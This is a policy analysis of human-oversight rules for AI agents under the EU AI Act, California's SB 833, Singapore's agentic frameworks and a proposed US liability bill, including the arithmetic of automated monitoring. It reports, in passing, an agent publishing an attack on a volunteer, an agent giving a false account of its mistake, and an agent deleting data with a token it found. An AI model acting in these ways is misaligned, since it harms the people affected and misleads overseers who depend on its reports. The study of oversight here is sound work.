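Two examples make the limits of the duty clearer. One agent reads CVs, ranks applicants and sends invitations and rejections. The other administers a company's servers, which includes installing updates, restarting programs and deleting old storage volumes.

| | Recruitment agent | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the Act? | Yes | Usually not |
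| Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | From 2 December 2027 | No, unless it is high-risk |
| Typical serious mistake | Rejects a qualified applicant unfairly | Deletes a live database |
| Time to harm | Hours or days, if rejections wait before going out | Possibly seconds |

The recruitment agent falls under Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only support a decision a person has already made. The provider assesses this itself, and no authority reviews the assessment in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a gap in protection, because people may rely heavily on a system that is only supposed to support them. An agent that ranks people by their CVs would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the Act always treats Annex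 III systems that profile people as high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues list no high-risk trigger for agents that write code and manage cloud infrastructure. A server agent could still be high-risk if it served as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but the Digital Omnibus narrowed what counts as one. A system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only automate work or improve performance don't qualify. An agent that cleans up storage for a power company is therefore probably outside the oversight duty, while one meant to shut down equipment before it overheats may be covered.

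A company that uses the server agent still has to support its staff's "AI literacy", a duty that covers all AI systems. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty too, because companies previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient literacy. Neither version requires anyone to supervise the agent.

The Act therefore classifies systems by their intended use, not by whether someone can undo their actions. So the oversight duty covers the agent that a person could realistically supervise, but not the one that might do its damage in seconds. This is because the high-risk rules aim to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the harm from a company wiping its own server falls mostly on that company.

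Agents outside the high-risk category can still harm people who never agreed to the risk. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Article 14 would probably not have applied, because contributing code is not an Annex III use.

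### Could a recruiter oversee the agent effectively?

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not define it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
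- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The recruitment agent shortlists 40, emails rejections to the other 360 and shows the shortlist to a recruiter.

The recruiter has too little causal power. They can remove someone from the shortlist, but the 360 rejections have already gone out. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overriding or disregarding a recommendation may be enough for a tool that assesses university applications. That works if the recommendation takes effect only after a person decides. The provider could therefore solve the problem by making the recruitment agent hold its emails until the recruiter approves them.

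Knowledge is harder to provide. The recruiter would need to see the rejected applications, not just the shortlist. Reading all 360 at two minutes each would take 12 hours, cancelling out much of the time saved by the agent. Sterz and colleagues suggest using software to set aside the evaluations that were clearly fair, so a person has fewer to review. They also point out that Article 14's list covers a system's output but not its input. A recruiter who sees an applicant's score without the CV can't tell that the agent mistook parental leave for unemployment.

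Self-control depends partly on working conditions. After several hours of reading similar CVs, even a conscientious recruiter may be unable to concentrate. Splitting the work over several days would help, if the employer allows the time.

Sterz and colleagues use hiring to show how a supervisor's intentions can go wrong. An HR manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may also have to guard against unfairness. These tasks conflict if the only way to correct an agent's unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring a report after every override could make this worse, because some people would leave the agent's decisions alone to avoid writing one. Article 14 has little to do with motives, so an employer could comply with much of it and still leave this conflict in place. A second person with no hiring target would probably be a better supervisor.

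The recruiter in this example fails the first two conditions and may fail the others. Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility, so this recruiter would not be responsible for unfair rejections they could not see or prevent. Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition is not a legal test.

The four conditions help find weak points, but they don't determine how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose because the answer varies with the situation. An employer could test whether its overseers have enough by planting errors, such as a few qualified applicants among the rejections.

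### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14 requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that adding a warning to the screen is not enough to comply, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works can't know whether the oversight is effective. Even on this stricter reading, an authority would struggle to prove a breach.

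Awareness is a state of mind, so biased decisions would usually be the best evidence that a supervisor lacked it. But a single decision rarely reveals a bias. A recruiter who accepts a poor ranking may have trusted the agent too much, or may have read the CVs carefully and misjudged them. An investigator would need to examine many decisions and ideally run an experiment, which would be slow and expensive.

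Medical research provides an example of such evidence. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians used MRI scans to diagnose a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This doesn't show that the AI made their diagnoses less accurate overall, because the AI may have prevented other errors.

The MRI researchers had two advantages over a court. In their crossover study, the same people worked under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their performance. Their question also had a right answer, because a ligament is either torn or not. A court usually can't find out what a recruiter would have decided without the agent, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with.

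Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the second problem with a hiring system. Its provider sets a fairness test under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women:

women's rate ÷ men's rate = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

The selection fails the test, but the employer may still consider it fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios, and with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%. If the recruiter approved the original list, it would be hard to show whether they had deferred to the system or had good reason to approve it.

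It may also be unclear which company is at fault. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload and training, which also affect automation bias. Only the provider's duties explicitly mention this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should give deployers a matching duty for the causes they control. This is a sensible reading, but a deployer could contest it in court.

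For now, they see expert testimony as the only workable form of proof. A psychologist could review the training, the instructions and when the recruiter made each decision. Logs showing 360 approvals in six minutes would be strong evidence of poor oversight, whatever the recruiter knew about automation bias.

A rule about working conditions, like the US rules for pipeline control rooms, would be easier to enforce than a rule about awareness. But Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, warns that procedures are a poor measure of whether people can override a system.

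Laux and Ruschemeier worry that a stricter duty could also lead providers to protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to reject too many recommendations. In recruitment, that could replace the agent's errors with the recruiter's own errors or prejudice.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives job applicants some protection by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had been decisive, even though someone else formally made the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter sign off if the agent's ranking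 determines the outcome.

### Whether the Act fits agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the position that the Act already covers agents. It explains that agents are not a separate legal category, but that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model include them, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating their safety and security.

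Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it works poorly in practice. They say its oversight rules assume that people can understand a system's actions and halt or reverse them. An agent that places orders or carries out transactions may act too fast for people to do this, and it may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. They also object that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as human attention, when controlling agents requires technical measures such as automated logging and software that detects unusual behaviour.

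The objection about safe states is stronger than the one about human attention, because some tasks, such as moving customer records, have no safe point to stop partway through. The objection about human attention is only partly right, because Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and these could include automatic limits. The article's main weakness is that it doesn't specify when such limits are necessary. The new standards could fix this for high-risk agents by requiring providers to define a safe state for each type of task, and to make the agent wait for approval if a task has none.

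Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the timing of the Act's safety checks, arguing that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but it lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. The losses were trivial, but they show that good results in one workplace may not predict results in another. A recruitment agent that passed its checks with one employer's applicants could fail with another's.

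Nannini and colleagues are more sympathetic to the Act's design. They think lawmakers deliberately left out a special category for agents, because its definitions would need updating whenever the technology changed. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On this view, the provider of a recruitment agent may have to limit how much the agent adapts after release.

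The Commission is right that an agent can be an AI system under the Act, but that alone doesn't create a duty to oversee it. The server agent is an AI system, yet Articles 14 and 26 usually don't apply to it. Better standards wouldn't change that, because they only explain how to meet existing duties. To bring the server agent under the oversight duty, lawmakers would have to add its use to Annex III or write a rule based on what an agent can do, such as delete a company's only copy of its data.

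## California's SB 833 and mandatory real-time monitoring

SB 833, a California bill, would have required a person to monitor, in real time, AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure such as dams and power systems. The EU AI Act has no explicit requirement of this kind. The state Senate passed the bill in June 2025 with no votes against, but an Assembly committee stopped it in August 2026. The bill set no penalty for agencies that failed to monitor their systems.

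### Who had to watch what

The last version of the bill, dated 17 July 2025, appears on CalMatters' *SB 833* page. The bill covered any state agency responsible for operating, managing, overseeing or controlling access to critical infrastructure, and any AI system the agency used for those purposes. It defined critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate public health, safety or the economy. Its 16 example sectors included energy, transport, health care and water.

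For each of these systems, the agency needed a "human oversight mechanism" to ensure that a person did two things:

- monitored the system's operations in real time
- reviewed and approved any plan or action the system proposed before it went ahead.

Under the bill's monitoring requirement, the person watching did not need to be able to stop an action, so an employee with a read-only screen would arguably have satisfied it. Only the approval requirement provided the power to block an action.

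This version of the bill imposed no duties on private companies or local bodies. A Senate analysis discussed an AI tool that searches technical documents at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but the plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, is not a state agency.

Agencies would also have had to recognise which of their systems the bill covered, and they may not be good at this. When California's Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies about "high-risk" automated decision systems, 198 replied and all reported having none. *SB 833* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its hearing, found this hard to reconcile with how widely agencies use AI. The survey's definition, which was based on decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, differed from the bill's, but the result shows the risk of letting agencies classify their own systems.

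### Four versions of the text

The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced it as a statement of intent and amended it three times.

| Version | Main content | Exception | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Intent to ban AI from planning or acting on critical infrastructure without human oversight | None | None |
| 26 March 2025 | Monitoring and approval, for state agencies | Lifts both commands for an existing system if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilises it | None |
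| 7 July 2025 | Adds incident reporting, including by private companies | Same | Up to $500 a week for an unreported incident |
| 17 July 2025 | Removes incident reporting; agencies must name a responsible employee | Replaces approval with periodic review if approval is "substantially disruptive"; monitoring stays | None |

The March exception was hard to qualify for, but it exempted agencies from both the monitoring and approval requirements. The final exception was much easier to use and also covered new systems, but it applied only to approval, so agencies still had to monitor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as flexibility to fit each agency's circumstances. For a fast system, however, the change could have left a person watching actions that they no longer approved and perhaps couldn't stop.

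The final amendments also shifted work from the agency to an individual. Earlier versions required the agency to set up the oversight mechanism. The last version gave that job to the agency's "oversight personnel", meaning at least one employee whom the agency had designated and who had completed annual training. The oversight personnel would also decide whether approval was too disruptive and assess the agency's compliance each year. An employee who found a serious failure would therefore often be reporting on their own work. If an accident followed, that employee could easily become a moral crumple zone.

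### Unanimous votes and a quiet end

No legislator voted against SB 833 in any of its recorded policy votes. It passed two Senate committees 12 to 0 and 6 to 0, then the full Senate 37 to 0 on 3 June 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB833* lists the other three senators as absent. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15 to 0 in July.

In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost, placed SB 833 on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills above a certain cost. According to KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026), the file lets lawmakers and interest groups kill bills they dislike behind closed doors. The committee postponed its next hearing on the bill and then held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the bill's deadline for agencies to have oversight in place. The official history gives no reason.

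Sisney (2026) explains in *Urgency clauses in budget legislation* that California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year. A similar duty would therefore need a new bill in a later session.

Cost is a plausible reason for the committee's decision. Its staff estimated, in an analysis reproduced by CalMatters, that compliance might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Department of Technology expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, mainly on training and tracking. The Senate had earlier estimated the department's costs at about $933,000 a year. CAL FIRE, the state's fire service, said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but couldn't say what that cost.

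The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) gave the most detailed estimate. It expected to need six new full-time staff and to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards, including software. Six people working 40 hours each provide 240 hours a week, and keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168. Allowing for holidays, training and the annual assessments, the new staff could have watched roughly one screen continuously. If Cal OES ran several systems at night, it would need more people, or one person would have to watch them all.

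Before the session ended, lawmakers did approve human checks in another bill, SB 947, which would ban employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the decision. The bill would take effect in July 2027 if the governor signed it. A manager can usually take days to check a dismissal, so the timing condition is much easier to meet than for a machine that controls pumps.

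### Why industry opposed the bill

Industry objected mainly to the incident-reporting requirements in the version of 7 July 2025. That version would have required a company whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report certain AI failures to Cal OES, including those that caused deaths, disruption lasting over an hour, data breaches affecting more than 100 people or financial losses above $50,000. The deadline was four hours for a continuing urgent threat, 24 hours for a death or serious injury, 72 hours for major disruption or a data breach, and 14 days for anything else.

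TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that the reports would contain trade secrets the state might fail to protect. It also objected that Cal OES could publish individual incidents before anyone had established the facts, and that short deadlines would distract companies from fixing the problem. The deadlines ran from when a company knew or "should have known" of an incident, which TechNet said could make companies liable for problems they couldn't detect.

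Some of these objections had merit, since a company may well need more than four hours to find out whether an AI system caused a fault. But the company could state in a short initial report that the cause was still unknown, and the bill only required information "to the extent known or reasonably ascertainable". OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare portal intrusion suggests that a deadline can be useful.

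McNerney agreed to remove the reporting rules, partly because they might conflict with related bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this resolved the opponents' main concern. In the arguments the committee quotes, TechNet doesn't dispute that a person can monitor an AI system in real time, so the legislature heard little from industry about whether the bill's main requirement would work.

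Removing the reports also removed a source of evidence on that question. Each report would have had to include whether human oversight was in place during the incident and how well it helped detect or prevent the harm. After a few years, the reports might have given California an early record of when human oversight fails.

### A water network with 5,000 adjustments a day

Suppose a state department uses an AI agent to balance a water network. The agent opens valves and changes pump speeds 5,000 times a day, or about once every 17 seconds. Most adjustments are tiny, but a few could drain a reservoir or leave a hospital without water.

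If a person needed 30 seconds to approve each adjustment, the work would take almost 42 hours a day:

5,000 adjustments × 30 seconds = 150,000 seconds ≈ 41.7 hours

The designated employee could reasonably decide, without anyone else's agreement, that this was "substantially disruptive". The text didn't say how much disruption was substantial, and it referred to disruption of the AI system, not of the water supply. An employee could therefore argue that approval was too disruptive simply because it slowed the agent down, even if every customer still had water.

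Once the employee made that decision, the department had to use periodic review "instead". The text set no interval for the reviews and did not keep human approval for the few dangerous actions. If only five adjustments a day were large enough to matter and each took ten minutes to check, a person could approve all five in 50 minutes. A better exception would have required approval only for the large adjustments.

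The department might also avoid the exception by having someone approve a plan each morning, since the command applied to "any plan or action". It could then argue that the day's adjustments merely carried out an approved plan. This would take little effort, but the person would approve the plan before anyone knew about that afternoon's burst pipe.

The bill also left unclear what would count as monitoring. An employee could read each adjustment as it happened, watch the network's pressures and reservoir levels with alarms for unusual readings, or check an hourly summary. Reading every adjustment is the most literal form of monitoring but probably the least useful, because almost all of them would be harmless and the reader's attention would soon fade. Watching pressures and levels is closer to what pipeline controllers do, and should give a person time to act when a reservoir is draining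 slowly. An hourly summary is hard to describe as "real time", but the text gave no definition that would rule it out.

Proving a breach would depend largely on records that the bill didn't require the department to keep.

| Possible breach | What might prove it |
|---|---|
| The department designated or trained nobody | Staff and training records |
| Nobody did the annual assessment | No summary at the Department of Technology |
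| The agent acted without a required approval | A log matching each action to an approval, if the department kept one |
| Nobody watched the network | Shift rosters, login times or unanswered alarms |
| The employee wrongly called approval disruptive | Written reasons, if the employee recorded any |

The easiest breaches to prove involve missing paperwork. Rosters and login times would not show whether the person at the screen was paying attention.

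### The missing penalty

The last version contained no fine, licence penalty or other sanction for failing to monitor. The earlier $500 penalty applied only to unreported incidents. An organisation that hid an incident for a year would have owed at most about $26,000, or 1% of what Cal OES expected to spend each year complying with the later version.

A larger fine might not have helped much, because a fine on a state agency mostly moves public money from one account to another. A shutdown order like the one at Peach Bottom would probably have been more effective, but the agency would have needed staff who could run the infrastructure by hand in the meantime.

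Outsiders would also have struggled to find out about a breach. Agencies would have had to send the Department of Technology only a summary of their annual assessment, and the privacy committee's proposed text exempted those summaries from public records requests. The final text had a different confidentiality clause, which named Cal OES rather than the Department of Technology, so it is unclear what the public could have seen.

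The bill could still have changed what agencies did. Many public bodies follow the law without the threat of a fine, and a statutory duty would have given managers a reason to request funding for staff and training. But the bill would have worked mainly for agencies that already wanted to comply.

### Green's burden of proof

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. SB 833 came later, but his two criticisms apply to it. He argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight that such policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to its human overseer instead of fixing the tool. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can avoid responsibility.

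The dangerous-command experiment, in which people stopped only 13.6% of harmful commands, supports the first criticism. Working conditions can make the task even harder. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to a summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

A reliable system may also make the person who checks it less vigilant. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that give people direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time, and that reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors when the systems later gave incorrect guidance. The water agent would present a similar problem if it made good adjustments for months before its first bad one.

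Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

For the water network, the department could run the agent in a simulator, insert 50 harmful adjustments across several weeks of normal shifts, and count how many the staff caught before the water pressure fell too low. If they caught 45, the department would have decent evidence for its plan. If they caught seven, it would have to redesign the oversight, add automatic limits or keep running the network without the agent. Under SB 833, by contrast, the department could have started using the agent immediately and assessed it once a year, with no explicit requirement to measure how many errors people caught.

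One difficulty with Green's proposal is that someone has to decide how many missed errors are acceptable, which should depend partly on how often staff make mistakes without the agent. Public review is also awkward for infrastructure, because a report on which faults the operators miss would help an attacker. Independent experts could review the details in private, but the public would then have to trust their judgement.

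### The supporters' reply

Sen. Jerry McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to overseeing AI in critical infrastructure. In his office's press release, *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, he called the bill's rules "commonsense safeguards". Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure" and that a serious accident would cost far more than the bill. Transparency Coalition.ai, the other registered supporter, warned that without the bill, AI could make consequential decisions that no person had reviewed.

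The best reply to Green is that a person who misses most errors can still be worth paying if the errors are expensive enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the water agent causes a $100 million accident once every ten years, an average loss of $10 million a year. Staffing one monitoring position around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees, who cost $630,000 a year at $150,000 each. If they prevent only 13.6% of accidents, they save an average of $1.36 million a year, more than twice their cost. Trained operators watching slowly changing pressures might prevent considerably more.

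The calculation assumes that the department changes nothing else. If the department skips automatic pressure limits because someone is at the screen, and those limits would have prevented half the accidents, it gives up $5 million a year in protection to gain $1.36 million. Green's concern about a false sense of security is essentially that agencies will make this trade. SB 833 required only the operators, though supporters could answer that an agency should have both the operators and the limits.

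Supporters could also have answered much of Green's objection with a fairly small amendment. Agencies already had to assess the safety of their systems every year, and the bill could have required them to plant faults as part of that assessment and report how many their staff caught. This test would come later than Green wants, after the agency had started using the system, but it would show whether the person monitoring the system was preventing anything.

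## Two alternatives to a general duty to watch

SB 833 would have required a person to monitor every AI system that California's agencies used to run critical infrastructure. Singapore's guidance on agents gives people a narrower role, approving the riskiest actions and responding to alerts from monitoring software. A bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026 would make companies liable when their agents hack computers, but would leave the companies largely free to decide how to prevent the hacking.

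### How Singapore sorts an agent's actions

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It asks organisations to estimate the risk of an agent before using it. The severity of a mistake depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether someone can reverse its actions. The likelihood of a mistake depends on how much freedom the agent has, how complex its task is, and whether it reads untrusted material such as web pages.

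IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care
- irreversible actions, such as making payments, permanently deleting data or sending messages
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

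Under these rules, the accounting agent could read an invoice freely but would need the clerk's approval before paying it. Read literally, the rules would also require approval for the agent's confirmation email to the supplier, which would double the number of approvals the clerk has to give, for little benefit.

In one of the framework's company examples, Dayos, which automates office software, scored each type of request to its own IT department by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

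| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security or permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

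The agent can't carry out the most dangerous tenth of requests, so Dayos doesn't rely on an engineer's approval for them. The lowest tier is more questionable, because Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. Withdrawing someone's access doesn't erase the files they have already copied, and the audit might not find the mistake until well after they copied them.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different permission rules for different tools. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. These rules reduce the number of prompts, but a command that was harmless when the user approved it may be dangerous later. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a new command looks suspicious, even when it resembles an approved one. It also explains complex commands in plain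 language, which could help people who can't read them. IMDA's account gives no figures on whether users catch dangerous commands more often as a result.

IMDA recommends checking the approvers too, by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take to answer. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests having the system block it by default.

### A checkpoint for agents in finance

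In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more technical framework with a group of banks and technology companies. They called it Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It places a software check between an agent's decision and the resulting action, much like the automatic limits that block bad share orders. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four parts, which would handle a payment as follows:

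1. The software confirms that the agent is on the institution's register.
2. It looks up the rules that apply to the payment, including company policies, legal requirements and the customer's instructions.
3. It blocks the payment, sends it to a person, lets it through, or lets it through with a flag for monitoring.
4. It records the decision in a log that accepts new entries and reveals any tampering with old ones.

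The log includes the proposed action, the rules the software applied and the outcome, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent also has to state why it wants to act and what evidence supports the action. An investigator should treat that statement cautiously, since Lemkin's agent gave him a confident but false account of its mistake.

The protection depends on the rules. If they hold only payments above €50,000, the forged €40,000 invoice is paid and the log shows the system worked as intended.

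Institutions can build SAFR into the agent so that it produces a record before each action, or they can install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. A gateway is probably safer for an agent that might look for a way around its controls. If all the PocketOS agent's traffic had to pass through a gateway, the gateway could have caught the deletion command even though the agent used a token it had found.

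Neither framework is binding. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes IMDA's framework as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. SAFR has even less official force because it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). A bank that ignores SAFR breaks no rule, although its ordinary legal duties to customers still apply. The frameworks could gain some force indirectly if companies write them into contracts or courts use them as evidence of what a careful company does.

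### Automated monitoring and its false alerts

Software can also monitor all of an agent's actions and send only the suspicious ones to a person. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that companies already do this because agents often act too quickly and too frequently for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

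The difficulty is that even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

harmful actions flagged: 100 × 90% = 90

harmless actions flagged: 99,900 × 2% = 1,998

share of alerts that are real: 90 ÷ 2,088 ≈ 4.3%

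If each alert takes three minutes to review, the company needs about 104 hours of work a day. That is far less than the 5,000 hours needed to review everything, but 10 harmful actions pass without an alert. The table shows how the results change with a better detector.

| Method | Actions to review | Hours a day | Share that are harmful | Harmful actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
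| Catch 90%, wrongly flag 2% | 2,088 | 104 | 4.3% | 10 |
| Catch 99%, wrongly flag 2% | 2,097 | 105 | 4.7% | 1 |
| Catch 90%, wrongly flag 0.2% | About 290 | 14 | 31% | 10 |

Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes the workload, while wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones cuts it by about 86%. But a company often has to choose between the two, because a detector that raises fewer alerts usually misses more harmful actions.

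With the original detector, 104 hours of review a day would keep just over four people busy around the clock. But alerts would arrive at about 87 an hour, and the industrial guideline is at most 12 alarms an hour per person, so the company would need eight people on duty at all times. They would see 22 false alerts for every real one, so clicking "safe" could become a habit. If they recognised only half of the real alerts, roughly the rate at which people caught wrong answers in the Magentic-UI study, they would stop 45 harmful actions a day and 55 would go through.

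The people who monitor companies' networks for hackers already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that these analysts get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. The paper also reports that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Alerts about agents may also require more expertise. For example, a bank's reviewer may have to decide whether an agent made a reasonable judgement about a customer or discriminated against them.

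The software and the reviewers both cost money. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, once added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first check flagged. The cost of human reviewers is harder to cut. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent, while the model accounted for 20 to 25%.

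Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and logging less detail overall. They note that network security teams keep costs down by recording a sample of traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring general patterns but poorly for catching rare actions. In the example above, recording one action in 1,000 would capture a harmful one only about once every ten days.

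An alert also has to arrive in time for a reviewer to stop the action. Pausing every flagged action would let a reviewer prevent even a deletion that takes nine seconds, but it would also delay almost 2,000 harmless actions a day. A company could reasonably pause flagged deletions and payments while letting the agent continue with flagged edits to a draft.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Singapore's frameworks recommend particular precautions. The AI Agent Accountability Act would instead penalise companies for the damage their agents cause by hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on 1 October 2026. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.

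MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, summarises the standards the bill would set:

| | What they must have known | What they must have done or failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (roughly, the deployer) | That they were running the agent | Run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss |
| Developer | That the agent could hack, or facts that gave them reason to know it | Failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking |

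Developers could face criminal and civil liability, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences, so the government could sometimes act before an agent did damage.

The bill is meant to address a problem of intent. The CFAA generally applies to people who deliberately access a computer without permission, but a company may not know that its agent has broken into one. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm said at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement that this problem may make hacking laws written for human offenders hard to apply.

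The bill covers a fairly small part of what can go wrong with agents. It addresses harms like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, but an accounting agent that pays a forged invoice hasn't hacked anyone, and a coding agent that deletes a database its user allowed it to change probably hasn't either. Another Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, is much broader. It would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims when those systems cause harm, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

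The AI Agent Accountability Act is not law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators introduced it, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still called it a proposal on 9 November. Its prospects look uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China.

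### Would leaving an agent unwatched be reckless?

In US criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An operator who left an agent unwatched would meet that standard only if they also knew that the agent might hack something and had no good reason for taking the risk.

MeriTalk's summary refers to an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, which leaves some doubt about whose recklessness matters. An agent has no legally recognised state of mind, so a court would probably look at the operator's. Hawley's own description supports this reading, because he wrote that his legislation would make users liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

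An employer who leaves an accounting agent running overnight has little reason to expect hacking, and is probably not reckless, if the agent can read invoices and prepare payments but can't reach any other system. An operator is much more likely to be reckless if it gives a security-testing agent open internet access, removes its usual safeguards and leaves it alone for a weekend, especially if the agent broke into another company's system during an earlier test. Even then, the operator might have a defence if software confined the agent to approved targets, because live human monitoring is only one way to control the risk.

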